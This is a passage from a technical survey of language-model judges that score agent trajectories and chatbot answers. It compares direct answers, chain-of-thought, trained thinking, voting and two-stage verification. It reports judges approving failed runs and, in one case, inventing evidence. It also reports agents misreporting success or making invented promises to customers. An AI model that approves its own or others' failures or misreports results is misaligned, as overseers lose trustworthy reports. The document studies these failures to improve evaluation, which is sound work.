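| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94% → 97% | 17% → 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% |

The weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted most wrong answers once it saw the reasoning behind them. Seeing the reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at rejecting the small model's wrong answers, and its agreement with the true labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But it also rejected almost half of the correct answers. Its agreement rose only because 77% of the answers were wrong, so being stricter corrected more verdicts than it made wrong.

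When the wrong answers came from the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, even the strong judges accepted most of them. Tu and colleagues suggest that its reasoning looks plausible even when the answer is wrong. To test whether judges react to how smoothly the reasoning reads, they added true but irrelevant statements, such as the freezing point of water, to the start of the small model's reasoning. GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same.

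These judges had to answer without writing any reasoning of their own, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would have reduced the effect. They also had no record to consult and could only compare the answer with their existing knowledge. That may be why the effect is so much larger than in the phone and computer studies, where the judge had actions and screenshots to check.

A judge with a full record also needs an instruction to use it. *trajectory-judge* tested this with text records from a simulated customer-support desk. Each faulty run was a copy of a correct run with a single fault introduced, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the agent's final reply was identical to the one in the correct run.

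A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply marked many of these 200 faulty runs as faulty, but it marked the matching correct runs just as often. The same model, given the whole record and told to check every step, caught all 200 and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. When it had the whole record but had to judge only the reply, the difference between how often it marked faulty runs and matching correct runs as faulty dropped from 100 percentage points to 69.

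But the judge could check every step and still not check what the agent told the customer. Some faults were invented promises at the end of the reply, in one of four wordings. The judge caught one wording every time and the other three only once in 42 cases. An achievement invented by LMA3's relabeller should be harder to overlook, because the judge has to give a separate verdict on each achievement.

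### The same errors in a text game

LMA3's record contains only actions and observations, so the agent can't mislead the judge with a false account, but the judge can still make other errors. The cases below are invented examples, not errors that Colas and colleagues observed.

| Goal | What happens | Wrong verdict | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| slice the red potato | The agent enters the command, but the game replies that it needs a knife | yes | the filter that the agent never applied |
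| fry the yellow apple | The agent fries the yellow potato | yes | the product in the wrong row |
| cook several ingredients | The agent roasts one potato and nothing else | yes | the note that the agent didn't save |
| tidy up the kitchen | The agent closes the fridge but leaves the knife on a chair | yes | the cereal left in the cart |
| refrigerate the yellow apple | The agent puts the yellow apple in the fridge | no | the chat without a sent message |

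In the first case, the command itself misleads the judge. "Slice red potato" looks like a description of something that happened, and only the next line shows that it didn't. The solved examples in LMA3's prompt don't prepare the model for this, because every command in them succeeds. Refused commands should be rare during random play but more likely when the agent replays a stored sequence in a kitchen that has changed.

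Similar objects are common in the kitchen, which has yellow and red apples as well as yellow and red potatoes. A judge that matches "yellow" and "fry" but not the noun will approve the wrong food. This mistake is easier to avoid in text than on a crowded web page, because the reply includes the object's name. It is harder to avoid when the goal describes the object indirectly, as in "cook two red ingredients".

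The judge gets "several" wrong because it fails to count, an error that one of the solved examples in LMA3's prompt guards against. The prompt sets no similar standard for "tidy", so the fourth case is partly a matter of opinion. Closing the fridge does make the kitchen a little tidier. A judge that accepts any improvement could approve the goal in almost every episode, and people labelling the same trajectories might disagree with it and with each other.

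In the last case, the judge fails to connect "refrigerate" with putting something in the fridge. LMA3 depends on such connections for goals like "wield the knife", which probably means picking it up. But a judge can also treat too many words as synonyms. Someone might use "grill" and "roast" for the same meal, but the hand-coded test goals treat grilling, roasting and frying an apple as three different achievements. A judge that treats these words as interchangeable would approve "grill the red apple" after the agent had roasted it in the oven.

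## Direct answers and reasoning compared on agent trajectories

Colas and colleagues measured the accuracy of LMA3's judge only in the reasoning format. On the 100 human-labelled trajectories, its false negative and false positive rates were both 9%, which corresponds to errors on five of the 56 successes and four of the 44 failures.

The true rates are uncertain because there were so few errors. The 95% confidence interval is 81% to 96% for successes and 79% to 96% for failures, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The judge could plausibly approve anywhere from one in 28 failures to one in five.

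There is no such table for the answer-only judge, and a test of the same size would have revealed only a large difference. If dropping the reasoning lowered the true positive rate from 91% to 86%, a researcher would need about 630 successful trajectories for each format to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Fewer would be enough if both formats judged the same trajectories.

### Why LMA3's ablation doesn't isolate the judge

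Colas and colleagues trained agents without chain-of-thought reasoning as one of several ablations (experiments that remove a component to see what it contributes). This version also lacked the human-written tips that encourage the relabeller to describe more creative goals, so the fair comparison is with the version that lacked the tips but kept the reasoning.

Without reasoning, the agents discovered far fewer distinct goals, covering fewer kinds of action. They also did slightly worse on the 69 hand-coded test goals. After the hard-coded relabeller had searched their stored action sequences, the agents reached 96% of these goals on average, compared with 99% for agents with reasoning. This difference of about two goals is probably not due to chance, since the standard deviation across the five runs was only 0.7 percentage points in each version.

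The ablation removed reasoning from all three prompts, and the relabeller is a more likely cause of the drop in diversity than the judge because it writes the goal descriptions. Its prompt with reasoning also ends with a request for up to ten goals, while the one without reasoning gives no number and has solved examples that list six and five goals. The relabeller may have described fewer goals per episode just because it matched the number in the examples.

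The number of goals discovered is also a poor measure of the judge's accuracy. It would rise if the judge approved every description and fall if the judge correctly rejected more invented ones, so a drop doesn't show whether the verdicts got better or worse.

The results on the 69 test goals are even less direct evidence about the judge. A program decided whether each stored sequence reached each goal, so the judge could affect the result only through what the agent had stored and explored earlier. Colas and colleagues also report how often trained agents reached goals they had discovered themselves, but LMA3's own judge scored those attempts, so a more lenient judge would have raised the reported success rates.

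A direct test would have run both versions of the judge's prompt on the 100 labelled trajectories. The 200 calls would have cost about $1.60 at the prices of the time.

### The same judge with and without reasoning

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, compared direct answers and reasoning in judging agents that use websites and computers. They collected about 1,300 trajectories from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on shopping, classified-advertising and discussion sites, and OSWorld has 369 tasks in desktop applications. The agents succeeded on 47% of the VisualWebArena tasks and 22% of the OSWorld tasks.

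The judge in the main comparison was Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0. It received the task, a screenshot of each step and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning. It chose one of three labels: success if the agent did everything necessary, partial success if it did most of it, and failure if its steps were mostly incorrect. Andrade and colleagues counted only success as a yes.

In the chain-of-thought version, the judge wrote its reasoning, then its label, then feedback for the agent. The answer-only prompt was nearly identical but left out the instruction to reason. A third version also left out that instruction but turned on the model's trained thinking, with the largest available budget.

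The correct labels came from the benchmarks' own scripts. Andrade and colleagues fixed clear errors in the VisualWebArena scripts, such as wrong prices and faulty text matching. They found that the revised scripts matched human labels from AgentRewardBench on 98% of trajectories, up from 85%.

| Judge | VisualWebArena: accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate | OSWorld: accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate |
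|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64% | 91% | 44% | 68% | 97% | 60% |
| Chain-of-thought | 65% | 90% | 47% | 71% | 97% | 63% |
| Trained thinking | 70% | 90% | 55% | 78% | 95% | 73% |

Asking for reasoning raised the true negative rate by three percentage points on each benchmark and barely changed the true positive rate. With about 480 failures in one set and 290 in the other, each true negative rate has a margin of error of roughly five points. The comparison between formats is more precise because the judge evaluated the same trajectories in both, but any gain was small. Even with chain-of-thought, the judge labeled more than half of the failures on VisualWebArena as successes.

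Trained thinking helped more, raising the true negative rate by a further eight and ten points. Not every model gained this much. Over both benchmarks together, thinking raised the true negative rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 55% to 64%, but that of the largest Qwen3 model only from 51% to 53%. GPT-4.1 also reached 64% with ordinary chain-of-thought. GPT-5 with thinking was the strictest judge, recognising 78% of failures and 86% of successes.

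The term *agreement bias* for this leniency comes from Andrade and colleagues, who found that it persisted despite careful prompts and extra computation. One of their measures is

bias = (1/*n*) Σ (*r̂ᵢ* − *rᵢ**)

where *r̂ᵢ* is the judge's verdict on trajectory *i*, *rᵢ** is the correct verdict, and both are 1 for success and 0 for failure. The result is the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. On VisualWebArena it was 28 percentage points in the answer-only format, 26 with chain-of-thought and 23 with trained thinking. A judge that made many errors of both kinds could still score zero, so the measure is useful only alongside the two rates.

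All 14 judges compared had a positive bias on both benchmarks. The bias also appeared when the judge and the agent came from different model families, so it isn't just a preference for the judge's own output. The judge never saw the agent's reasoning, so the bias can't all come from agents persuading the judge.

### Why LMA3's judge recognised more failures

LMA3's judge and the Gemini judge recognised about the same share of successes, but LMA3's judge recognised 91% of failures, while the Gemini judge on VisualWebArena recognised only 47%. LMA3's model was two years older, so the gap probably comes from the task. The kitchen game reports every event in plain text, while a web judge has to read screenshots and notice steps the agent never took.

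How well a judge detects failures also depends on how the agent fails. On VisualWebArena, the Gemini judge recognised 63% of the failures of two weaker agents but only 47% of those of the strongest. A better agent fails after doing most things right, which is harder to detect. LMA3's policy replays stored actions and then acts at random, so when it misses a goal, the record may contain nothing that resembles the goal. A language-model player's failures would probably look more like successes.

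Long trajectories can also make a judge look better than it is. On OSWorld, three judges recognised on average 41% of the failures in attempts of up to ten steps and 89% in those of more than 30. But only 2% of the long attempts succeeded, and many had gone obviously wrong, such as when the agent kept opening irrelevant applications. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that judges find long records easier in general.

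### Two labels, three labels and repeated votes

The choice of labels affected the verdicts on VisualWebArena more than the instruction to reason did. When the judge had to choose between success and failure, without a partial success label, its true negative rate fell from 47% to 36% on VisualWebArena but only from 63% to 61% on OSWorld. The judge evidently approved many doubtful cases that it could otherwise have labeled partial success, which counts as failure.

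LMA3's judge answers yes or no, so the two-label version matches it more closely. But Andrade and colleagues report that version only with chain-of-thought, so their comparison of direct answers and reasoning covers only the three-label version. Reasoning might help more or less when there is no middle option.

They also tried 28 templates for eliciting the verdict, including ones with numerical scores, reordered criteria and an explicit "uncertain" option. The judge's answers clustered at the favourable end with every template, and few expressed uncertainty. When the template required a confidence score from 1 to 10, 74% of the trajectories scored near the maximum.

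Another common remedy is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Andrade and colleagues sampled eight answers for each trajectory at a high temperature. With chain-of-thought, voting changed the true negative rate from 47% to 48% on VisualWebArena and from 63% to 62% on OSWorld. Voting didn't help the thinking judge either.

Voting works when each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority of *n* answers (for odd *n*) is right with probability

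*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* > *n*/2

A majority vote of seven independent answers is right 99.7% of the time if each answer has a 90% chance of being right, but only about 46% of the time if each has a 48% chance. On the VisualWebArena failures, a single answer from the judge was right 48% of the time on average. The chance differs between trajectories, and voting makes the judge wrong more often on those where a single answer is usually wrong.

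The majority rule discarded useful information in the eight answers. In a follow-up test, the researchers used 605 labelled trajectories to fit a stricter rule for turning the share of success votes into a verdict. On the other 305, the stricter rule raised the true negative rate from 40% to 68% and accuracy from 65% to 72%, but lowered the true positive rate from 93% to 77%. The method needs hundreds of correct labels from the same benchmark, but a judge is most useful where such labels don't exist.

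### Reasoning in support of a wrong verdict

In its reasoning, the judge often followed the agent's steps and then approved them. In one task, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. It searched for the product, put the first result in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or paying. The judge wrote that the agent had added the cheapest suitable deodorant and completed all the necessary steps.

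In a second example, the agent had to get the cheapest red blanket. The judge's prompt came from an earlier study and included specific rules for web tasks. In its reasoning, the judge noted that the agent hadn't compared prices and called the agent's closing claim misleading, but it still marked the attempt a success because a red blanket was in the cart.

In the most extreme case, the agent had to find the location given in an advertisement with a Black Friday logo. It answered immediately, without opening the advertisement. The judge counted the attempt as a success and invented its evidence, writing that the location was on the product page when no screenshot of that page existed. The benchmark's script also counted the attempt as a success, because the answer happened to be right.

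These cases show how reasoning can fail to help, since a favourable retelling of the trajectory makes a favourable verdict more likely. But the answer-only judge approved slightly more failures, so they don't show that reasoning causes the leniency. Andrade and colleagues suspect that earlier training causes it, because training may teach models to please human raters and leave them unable to use some of what they know. Their experiments don't test this directly.

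In a kitchen game, the judge's reasoning has firmer evidence to cite. For "roast two ingredients in the oven", the judge has to name two events, and a reader can check that both happened. But for "prepare a healthy meal", the judge could describe a series of sensible actions and conclude that the player succeeded, much as the web judge did.

### Writing the criteria before seeing the trajectory

Andrade and colleagues propose a two-stage method, *self-grounded verification*. In the first stage, the judge sees only the task and the initial screenshot, and describes how someone would normally accomplish such a task. In the second, it receives this description along with the whole trajectory, reasons about them and gives its verdict. If *q* is the task, *s*₀ the first screenshot, *τ* the trajectory, *k* the description, *r* the reasoning and *v* the verdict, the judge draws

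*k* from *p*(*k* | *q*, *s*₀), then *r* and *v* from *p*(*r*, *v* | *q*, *τ*, *k*)

The agent's behaviour can't influence *k*, because the judge writes it before seeing what the agent did. For the deodorant task, the description included sorting the results by price, checking the packaging and paying. In the second stage, the judge rejected the attempt because the agent hadn't compared prices.

| Judge | VisualWebArena: accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate | OSWorld: accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate |
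|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 65% | 90% | 47% | 71% | 97% | 63% |
| Two stages | 76% | 84% | 71% | 83% | 92% | 81% |
| Two stages with trained thinking | 77% | 86% | 70% | 87% | 91% | 86% |

On VisualWebArena, the method caught 24 more of every 100 failures but also rejected six more of every 100 successes. It improved accuracy for all 14 judges and helped Gemini 2.5 Flash more than trained thinking did.

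The gain comes from separating the stages rather than from writing more. When the judge wrote the same kind of description in a single call, with the trajectory already in view, its true negative rate rose only from 47% to 49%. Splitting the same instructions into two calls raised it to 67%, and a dedicated prompt for the first stage raised it to 71%. In the single call, the judge tended to describe whatever the agent had done as the normal way to do the task, which is the same problem that Rosset and colleagues found.

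The description doesn't have to come from a strong model. When a smaller Gemini model wrote it, the true negative rate was 69%. Letting the judge search the web instead of writing a description didn't help; the true negative rate was 44%.

Giving judges tools to inspect the trajectory has had mixed results. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges on long computer tasks, compared direct prompting with judges that examined the trajectory through a coding agent. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when prompted directly and 80.9% with the coding agent Codex. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.6% when prompted directly and 7.2 points lower with another coding agent, OpenCode. Closer inspection can also make a judge too strict. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected one correct trajectory because a copy of a code repository was in the program's default folder instead of the Documents folder.

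Some of the successes that the two-stage judge rejects are debatable. If the agent buys the first product in the list and it happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark's script counts a success, but the judge rejects it because the agent never checked that it was. A person might agree with the judge, since the same behaviour would fail on most other products.

Other rejections are plain mistakes. One user would accept an answer from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest option across both states. For "tidy up the kitchen", a first stage might also require wiping the counter, which the game doesn't allow. An LMA3 judge using this method would probably need a list of the game's possible actions, and perhaps an instruction to describe only what the goal strictly requires. The method would add little for "slice the yellow potato", because the goal already states the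 criterion.

### What better verdicts do for the agent

Andrade and colleagues also tested whether feedback from the stricter, two-stage judge helped agents do better. In one experiment, the agent attempted each VisualWebArena task, received a verdict, wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and tried again. The success rate rose by up to 21 percentage points after three rounds with correct verdicts from the benchmark's scripts. It rose by up to 10.4 points with the two-stage judge, but improved little and soon levelled off with the ordinary chain-of-thought judge.

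In a second experiment, the judge intervened during the task. If it judged that the agent had stopped too early, it explained what was missing and the agent continued. On OSWorld and in the robot task, it also checked the agent at regular intervals.

| Task | No judge | Chain-of-thought judge | Two-stage judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| OSWorld | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Hanging a tool with a robot arm | 24% | 16% | 32% |

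The ordinary judge made little difference on the first two because it approved so many failures. On VisualWebArena, it approved flawed attempts in about 30% of the tasks, so the agent got no useful feedback on them. The robot results are weaker evidence because there were only 50 attempts per condition. The success rates of 24% and 32% represent 12 and 16 successes, a difference that could easily be chance. On VisualWebArena, the agent and two-stage judge together used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the agent and ordinary judge.

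The two-stage judge's false negatives did little harm in VisualWebArena. It wrongly rejected successful attempts in 7.4% of tasks, but only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure. An agent that is told to continue can check its work and give the same answer again. LMA3's agent has no such chance within an episode, because the judge reads the trajectory only after the episode ends.

These experiments show that an agent can benefit from a judge that recognises more failures. None of them included an answer-only judge, so they don't show how much of that benefit comes from ordinary chain-of-thought.

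### Judges that generate no text

*To Jev or Not to Jev* compares reasoning judges with *decision models* such as Jev, which write no text. In its test on 292 AgentRewardBench trajectories, the judges received the goal, each step's web address, action and up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning, and a text version of the final page, but no screenshots. Each judge gave a probability of success, and 0.5 or more counted as a yes.

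The test also includes GPT-5.6 with its reasoning turned on and off. In both cases, the visible reply contained only the verdicts and the probability, so this comparison tests the effect of trained reasoning rather than of prompting the model to reason. The true negative rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Reasons first | Precision | True positive rate | True negative rate | AUROC |
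|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | no | 65.3% | 88.0% | 78.5% | 0.887 |
| Jev 1.14 | no | 87.5% | 53.3% | 96.5% | 0.895 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | no | 77.4% | 70.7% | 90.5% | 0.921 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | no | 88.9% | 34.8% | 98.0% | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning off | no | 77.3% | 63.0% | 91.5% | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning on | yes | 81.1% | 65.2% | 93.0% | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 89.3% | 54.3% | 97.0% | 0.933 |

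With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 recognised two more successes and approved three fewer failures, a net gain of five correct verdicts out of 292. This improvement is small enough to be chance. Reasoning didn't help it detect unwanted side effects, but the evidence for this is weak because there were only 19 cases.

GPT-5.6 may have had little room to improve on the failed trajectories, since it already rejected 91.5% of them without reasoning. Andrade and colleagues point out that some AgentRewardBench trajectories come from weak agents that loop endlessly or run into broken pages, which makes the failures easy to recognise. Reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more in *OSWorld-Pro*, but the judge there had to track several subgoals in each record, as LMA3's judge does.

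The last column of the table, AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures how well a judge ranks the trajectories, regardless of where the line between yes and no falls:

AUROC = *P*(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ *P*(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻)

Here *s*⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen success and *s*⁻ that of a randomly chosen failure. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. If a judge halved all its probabilities, its AUROC would stay the same, but it would reject everything at a threshold of 0.5.

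The threshold had a large effect on the results. Kev-4B and Claude Haiku 5.5 ranked the trajectories about equally well, but Kev-4B recognised far more of the successes. It also had the highest F1 of all the judges, 75.0%, because its scores made it lenient at the threshold of 0.5. With its threshold raised to about match the precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B recognised only 29.3% of the successes. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the trajectories best but had a lower F1 than either version of GPT-5.6 because it was more cautious at 0.5.

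Written reasoning wasn't necessary to rank trajectories well. The AUROC of pplx-decider 1.2, a decision model that answers directly, was statistically indistinguishable from those of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 with reasoning. But decision models are trained differently, so this comparison doesn't show how well an ordinary model would do without reasoning. Comparing GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning gives better evidence on that, and its AUROC rose only from 0.907 to 0.918 with reasoning.

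Andrade and colleagues' judges mostly returned labels, which leave no threshold to adjust afterwards. Adding the true positive and true negative rates gives a rough indication of whether a judge got better at telling successes from failures or just became stricter. A judge that guesses at random scores 100 on this sum, however often it labels a trajectory a success. On VisualWebArena, the sum was 135 for the answer-only format, 137 for chain-of-thought, 145 for trained thinking and 155 for the two-stage method. The two-stage method's gain wasn't only due to strictness, because the method also improved the ranking when the judge gave numerical scores, raising the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74.

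LMA3's judge answers yes or no, so the prompt and the solved examples implicitly set the threshold for a yes. Removing the reasoning could shift that threshold even if the model distinguished successes from failures equally well. A comparison of LMA3's judge with and without reasoning would therefore have to report both false positive and false negative rates, and preferably a probability for each verdict.

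## What reasoning does to language-model judges in general

In most research on language-model judges, the judge evaluates text rather than an agent. It scores a chatbot's answer or picks the better of two. This became a common method in 2023. The MT-Bench paper introduced a set of open-ended questions with human preferences between the answers, and found that strong models agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. It also gave early evidence that judges did better if they reasoned first. G-Eval, from the same year, based its scores on the probabilities a model gave to every possible score, rather than on the single score it wrote. In 2024, Yixin Liu and colleagues compared many ways of prompting a judge and found that chain-of-thought could make the verdicts worse. Wang, Zhang and Choi point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*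 (2025) that this comparison considered only what the judges wrote, not the probabilities behind it.

Studies of text judges use "reasoning" to mean different things. Some prompt an ordinary model to reason briefly before giving its verdict; this is chain-of-thought, as used in LMA3. Others turn a model's trained reasoning on and off. A model can also explain its verdict afterwards, when the explanation can no longer change it. A result for one of these doesn't necessarily hold for the others.

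### How chain-of-thought can hide doubt

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small open models as judges, with and without an instruction to explain briefly before answering. They used pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. Of these, 2,985 pairs came from RewardBench, which has categories for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 came from MT-Bench, limited to pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. The models either scored the responses from 1 to 9 or chose the better one.

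A model that is about to write a score has a probability for each number. The usual method takes the most likely number and ignores the rest. Wang and colleagues also computed the mean,

*s̄* = Σ *k* · *p*(*k*), summed over *k* = 1, …, 9

where *p*(*k*) is the probability of the score *k*. With the mean, judges that answered directly were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons (four judges, two ways of scoring and five sets of questions). But when the judges had to rank two responses without scoring them, the small models did better with chain-of-thought. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, using the mean throughout:

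| Judge | Scoring one response at a time: with CoT | Without CoT | Ranking two responses: with CoT | Without CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Without chain-of-thought, Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained specially for judging, ranked these pairs no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small model can't compare two texts at once unless it can write down intermediate steps. Scores can serve as such steps. When the small models scored both responses in one prompt instead of ranking them, they mostly no longer needed chain-of-thought.

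Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism to explain why reasoning makes the scores worse, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a judge scores two answers to the same question. For each answer, it has a 60% chance of reasoning that the answer is sound and deserves a 7. The other 40% of the time, it reasons that answer A contains an unusually good example and deserves a 9, or that answer B leaves out something important and deserves a 4.

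| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning* | | |
| Probabilities | 60% for 7, 40% for 9 | 60% for 7, 40% for 4 |
| Most likely score | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| *After reasoning* | | |
| Probabilities | 96% for 7, 2% each for 6 and 8 | 96% for 7, 2% each for 6 and 8 |
| Most likely score | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.20 |

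Without reasoning, the probabilities reflect both lines of thought, so A has a higher mean score than B even though 7 is the most likely score for each. When the judge reasons, it has to write down one line of thought. It writes the likelier one and then gives a score that fits it. The score is now almost certain to be 7 for both answers, and the probabilities no longer show that the judge might have scored A higher or B lower.

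In the notation used earlier for the prompt *x*, the reasoning *r* and the verdict *v*, the probability of a verdict over all possible lines of reasoning is

*p*(*v* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) · *p*(*v* | *x*, *r*), summed over *r*

A judge that writes a single piece of reasoning *r*\* reveals only *p*(*v* | *x*, *r*\*). For scores, the variance over all lines of reasoning splits into two parts:

Var(*v* | *x*) = E[Var(*v* | *x*, *r*)] + Var(E[*v* | *x*, *r*])

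The first part is the doubt that remains once the judge has reasoned. The second is the doubt about which line of reasoning to follow, and a single sample can't show it. Sampling many pieces of reasoning and averaging the scores would bring it back at many times the cost, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this. (A direct answer doesn't compute this sum either. The model does less work before a direct answer, so its probabilities may differ from the average over reasoned ones.)

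The measured spreads fit this account. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation averaged 0.039 with chain-of-thought and 0.103 without it. The spread was narrower with chain-of-thought in every such comparison, for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier work had found the same narrowing in numerical problems, where it improved the answers. An arithmetic problem has only one right answer, so settling on that answer discards no useful information.

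Chain-of-thought makes a judge less uncertain, which matters more when the verdict uses the mean of the judge's score distribution than when it uses only the most likely score. For the four judges scoring RewardBench responses one at a time, removing chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 points with the most likely score. Ties account for much of the difference. Without chain-of-thought, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely score was the same for both responses in 35% of pairs, and the mean was higher for the better response in 69% of those pairs.

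LMA3's code reads only the yes or no that the judge writes, so a judge like LMA3's would miss most of this benefit. When only the most likely score counted, direct answers still did better in 26 of the 40 comparisons and tied in two, but the margins were usually smaller. The accuracy of GPT-4o's most likely scores on single responses fell from 85.1% to 84.0% on RewardBench without chain-of-thought. Wang and colleagues used only one chain-of-thought prompt for each way of judging and did not try to improve it.

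### Judges that did better with reasoning

Studies of trained reasoning are more favourable. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models, whose trained reasoning, or thinking, can be on or off. The prompt was the same in both modes, and the judges saw each RewardBench pair in both orders. They also tried to improve the judge without thinking, for example by adding a rubric (a list of criteria) or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, were as follows:

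| RewardBench category | Thinking off | Off, with a rubric | Off, with a reference answer | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 90.0% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 78.5% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

Thinking raised the average by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation, because the judge had to process a much longer prompt for every pair.

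The gain was largest in the reasoning category (maths and coding problems) and negligible for ordinary chat, where the judge was already right 95% of the time. The exception was safety, where the 4-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models both did much better with a rubric than with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues explain that a safety verdict depends on a policy, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request and what a good refusal looks like. The rubric stated that policy, which the judge would otherwise have to infer even when thinking.

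Thinking also wasn't enough to make a very weak model a good judge. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 64% to 83% accuracy on ordinary chat but stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than guessing.

Reasoning might also make a judge more consistent. In the study of Qwen 3, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict after the two responses were swapped in 83% of cases without thinking and 91% with it. When Jayarao and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter, the judge's consistency was 89% without thinking and 94% with it.

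The evidence on how prompted explanations affect consistency is weaker than it first appears. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested thirteen judges on 650 questions with six answers each. The judges compared every pair of answers in both orders, first with an explanation before the verdict and later without one. The questions were split into an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, where all six answers came from a single model and so differed only subtly.

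| Judge | Easy pairs: with explanation | Without | Hard pairs: with explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Average of all thirteen | 14.7% | 16.6% | 41.3% | 43.6% |

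The figures are the share of pairs on which the judge contradicted itself when the order changed. Removing the explanation made ten of the thirteen judges less consistent on the easy pairs, but only seven on the hard pairs. Several strong judges became more consistent. Some judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, are reasoning models and may have kept reasoning even when the prompt no longer asked for an explanation, which could explain why their results barely changed. Wang and colleagues found that chain-of-thought made severe bias towards one position more common, so the effect of a prompted explanation on consistency seems to depend on the model.

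*To Jev or Not to Jev*, from November 2026, reports results for much stronger judges. It tests both GPT-5.6 and the small Qwen3.5-4B with their trained reasoning off and on. The judges' visible replies contained no explanation in either mode.

| Test | What the judge has to do | GPT-5.6: reasoning off | On | Qwen3.5-4B: reasoning off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | pick the correct one of two answers | 84.4% | 93.1% | 65.6% | 84.0% |
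| LLMBar | pick the response that follows the instructions | 87.8% | 89.6% | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | pick the best of four responses | 82.7% | 87.8% | 72.3% | 85.0% |
| PPE | score 16 answers and put a correct one first | 74.4% | 91.2% | not tested | not tested |

With reasoning, GPT-5.6 got about 30 more of the 350 pairs right on JudgeBench, but only about eight more of 419 on LLMBar, which could be chance. GPT-5.6 may have gained less on LLMBar because it had little room to improve. Even the best judge in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking, reached only 91.4% on that test. This explanation is likelier than the idea that reasoning helps a judge check facts and calculations but not whether a response follows instructions, because the smaller model gained 17 points on LLMBar with reasoning.

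The small model gained from reasoning but was slow, taking a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop. In 26% to 63% of cases, depending on the test, it used up its 4,000 tokens and had to answer before it finished reasoning.

Trained reasoning made GPT-5.6 more consistent. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 9.7% of its JudgeBench verdicts with reasoning off and 1.4% with reasoning on.

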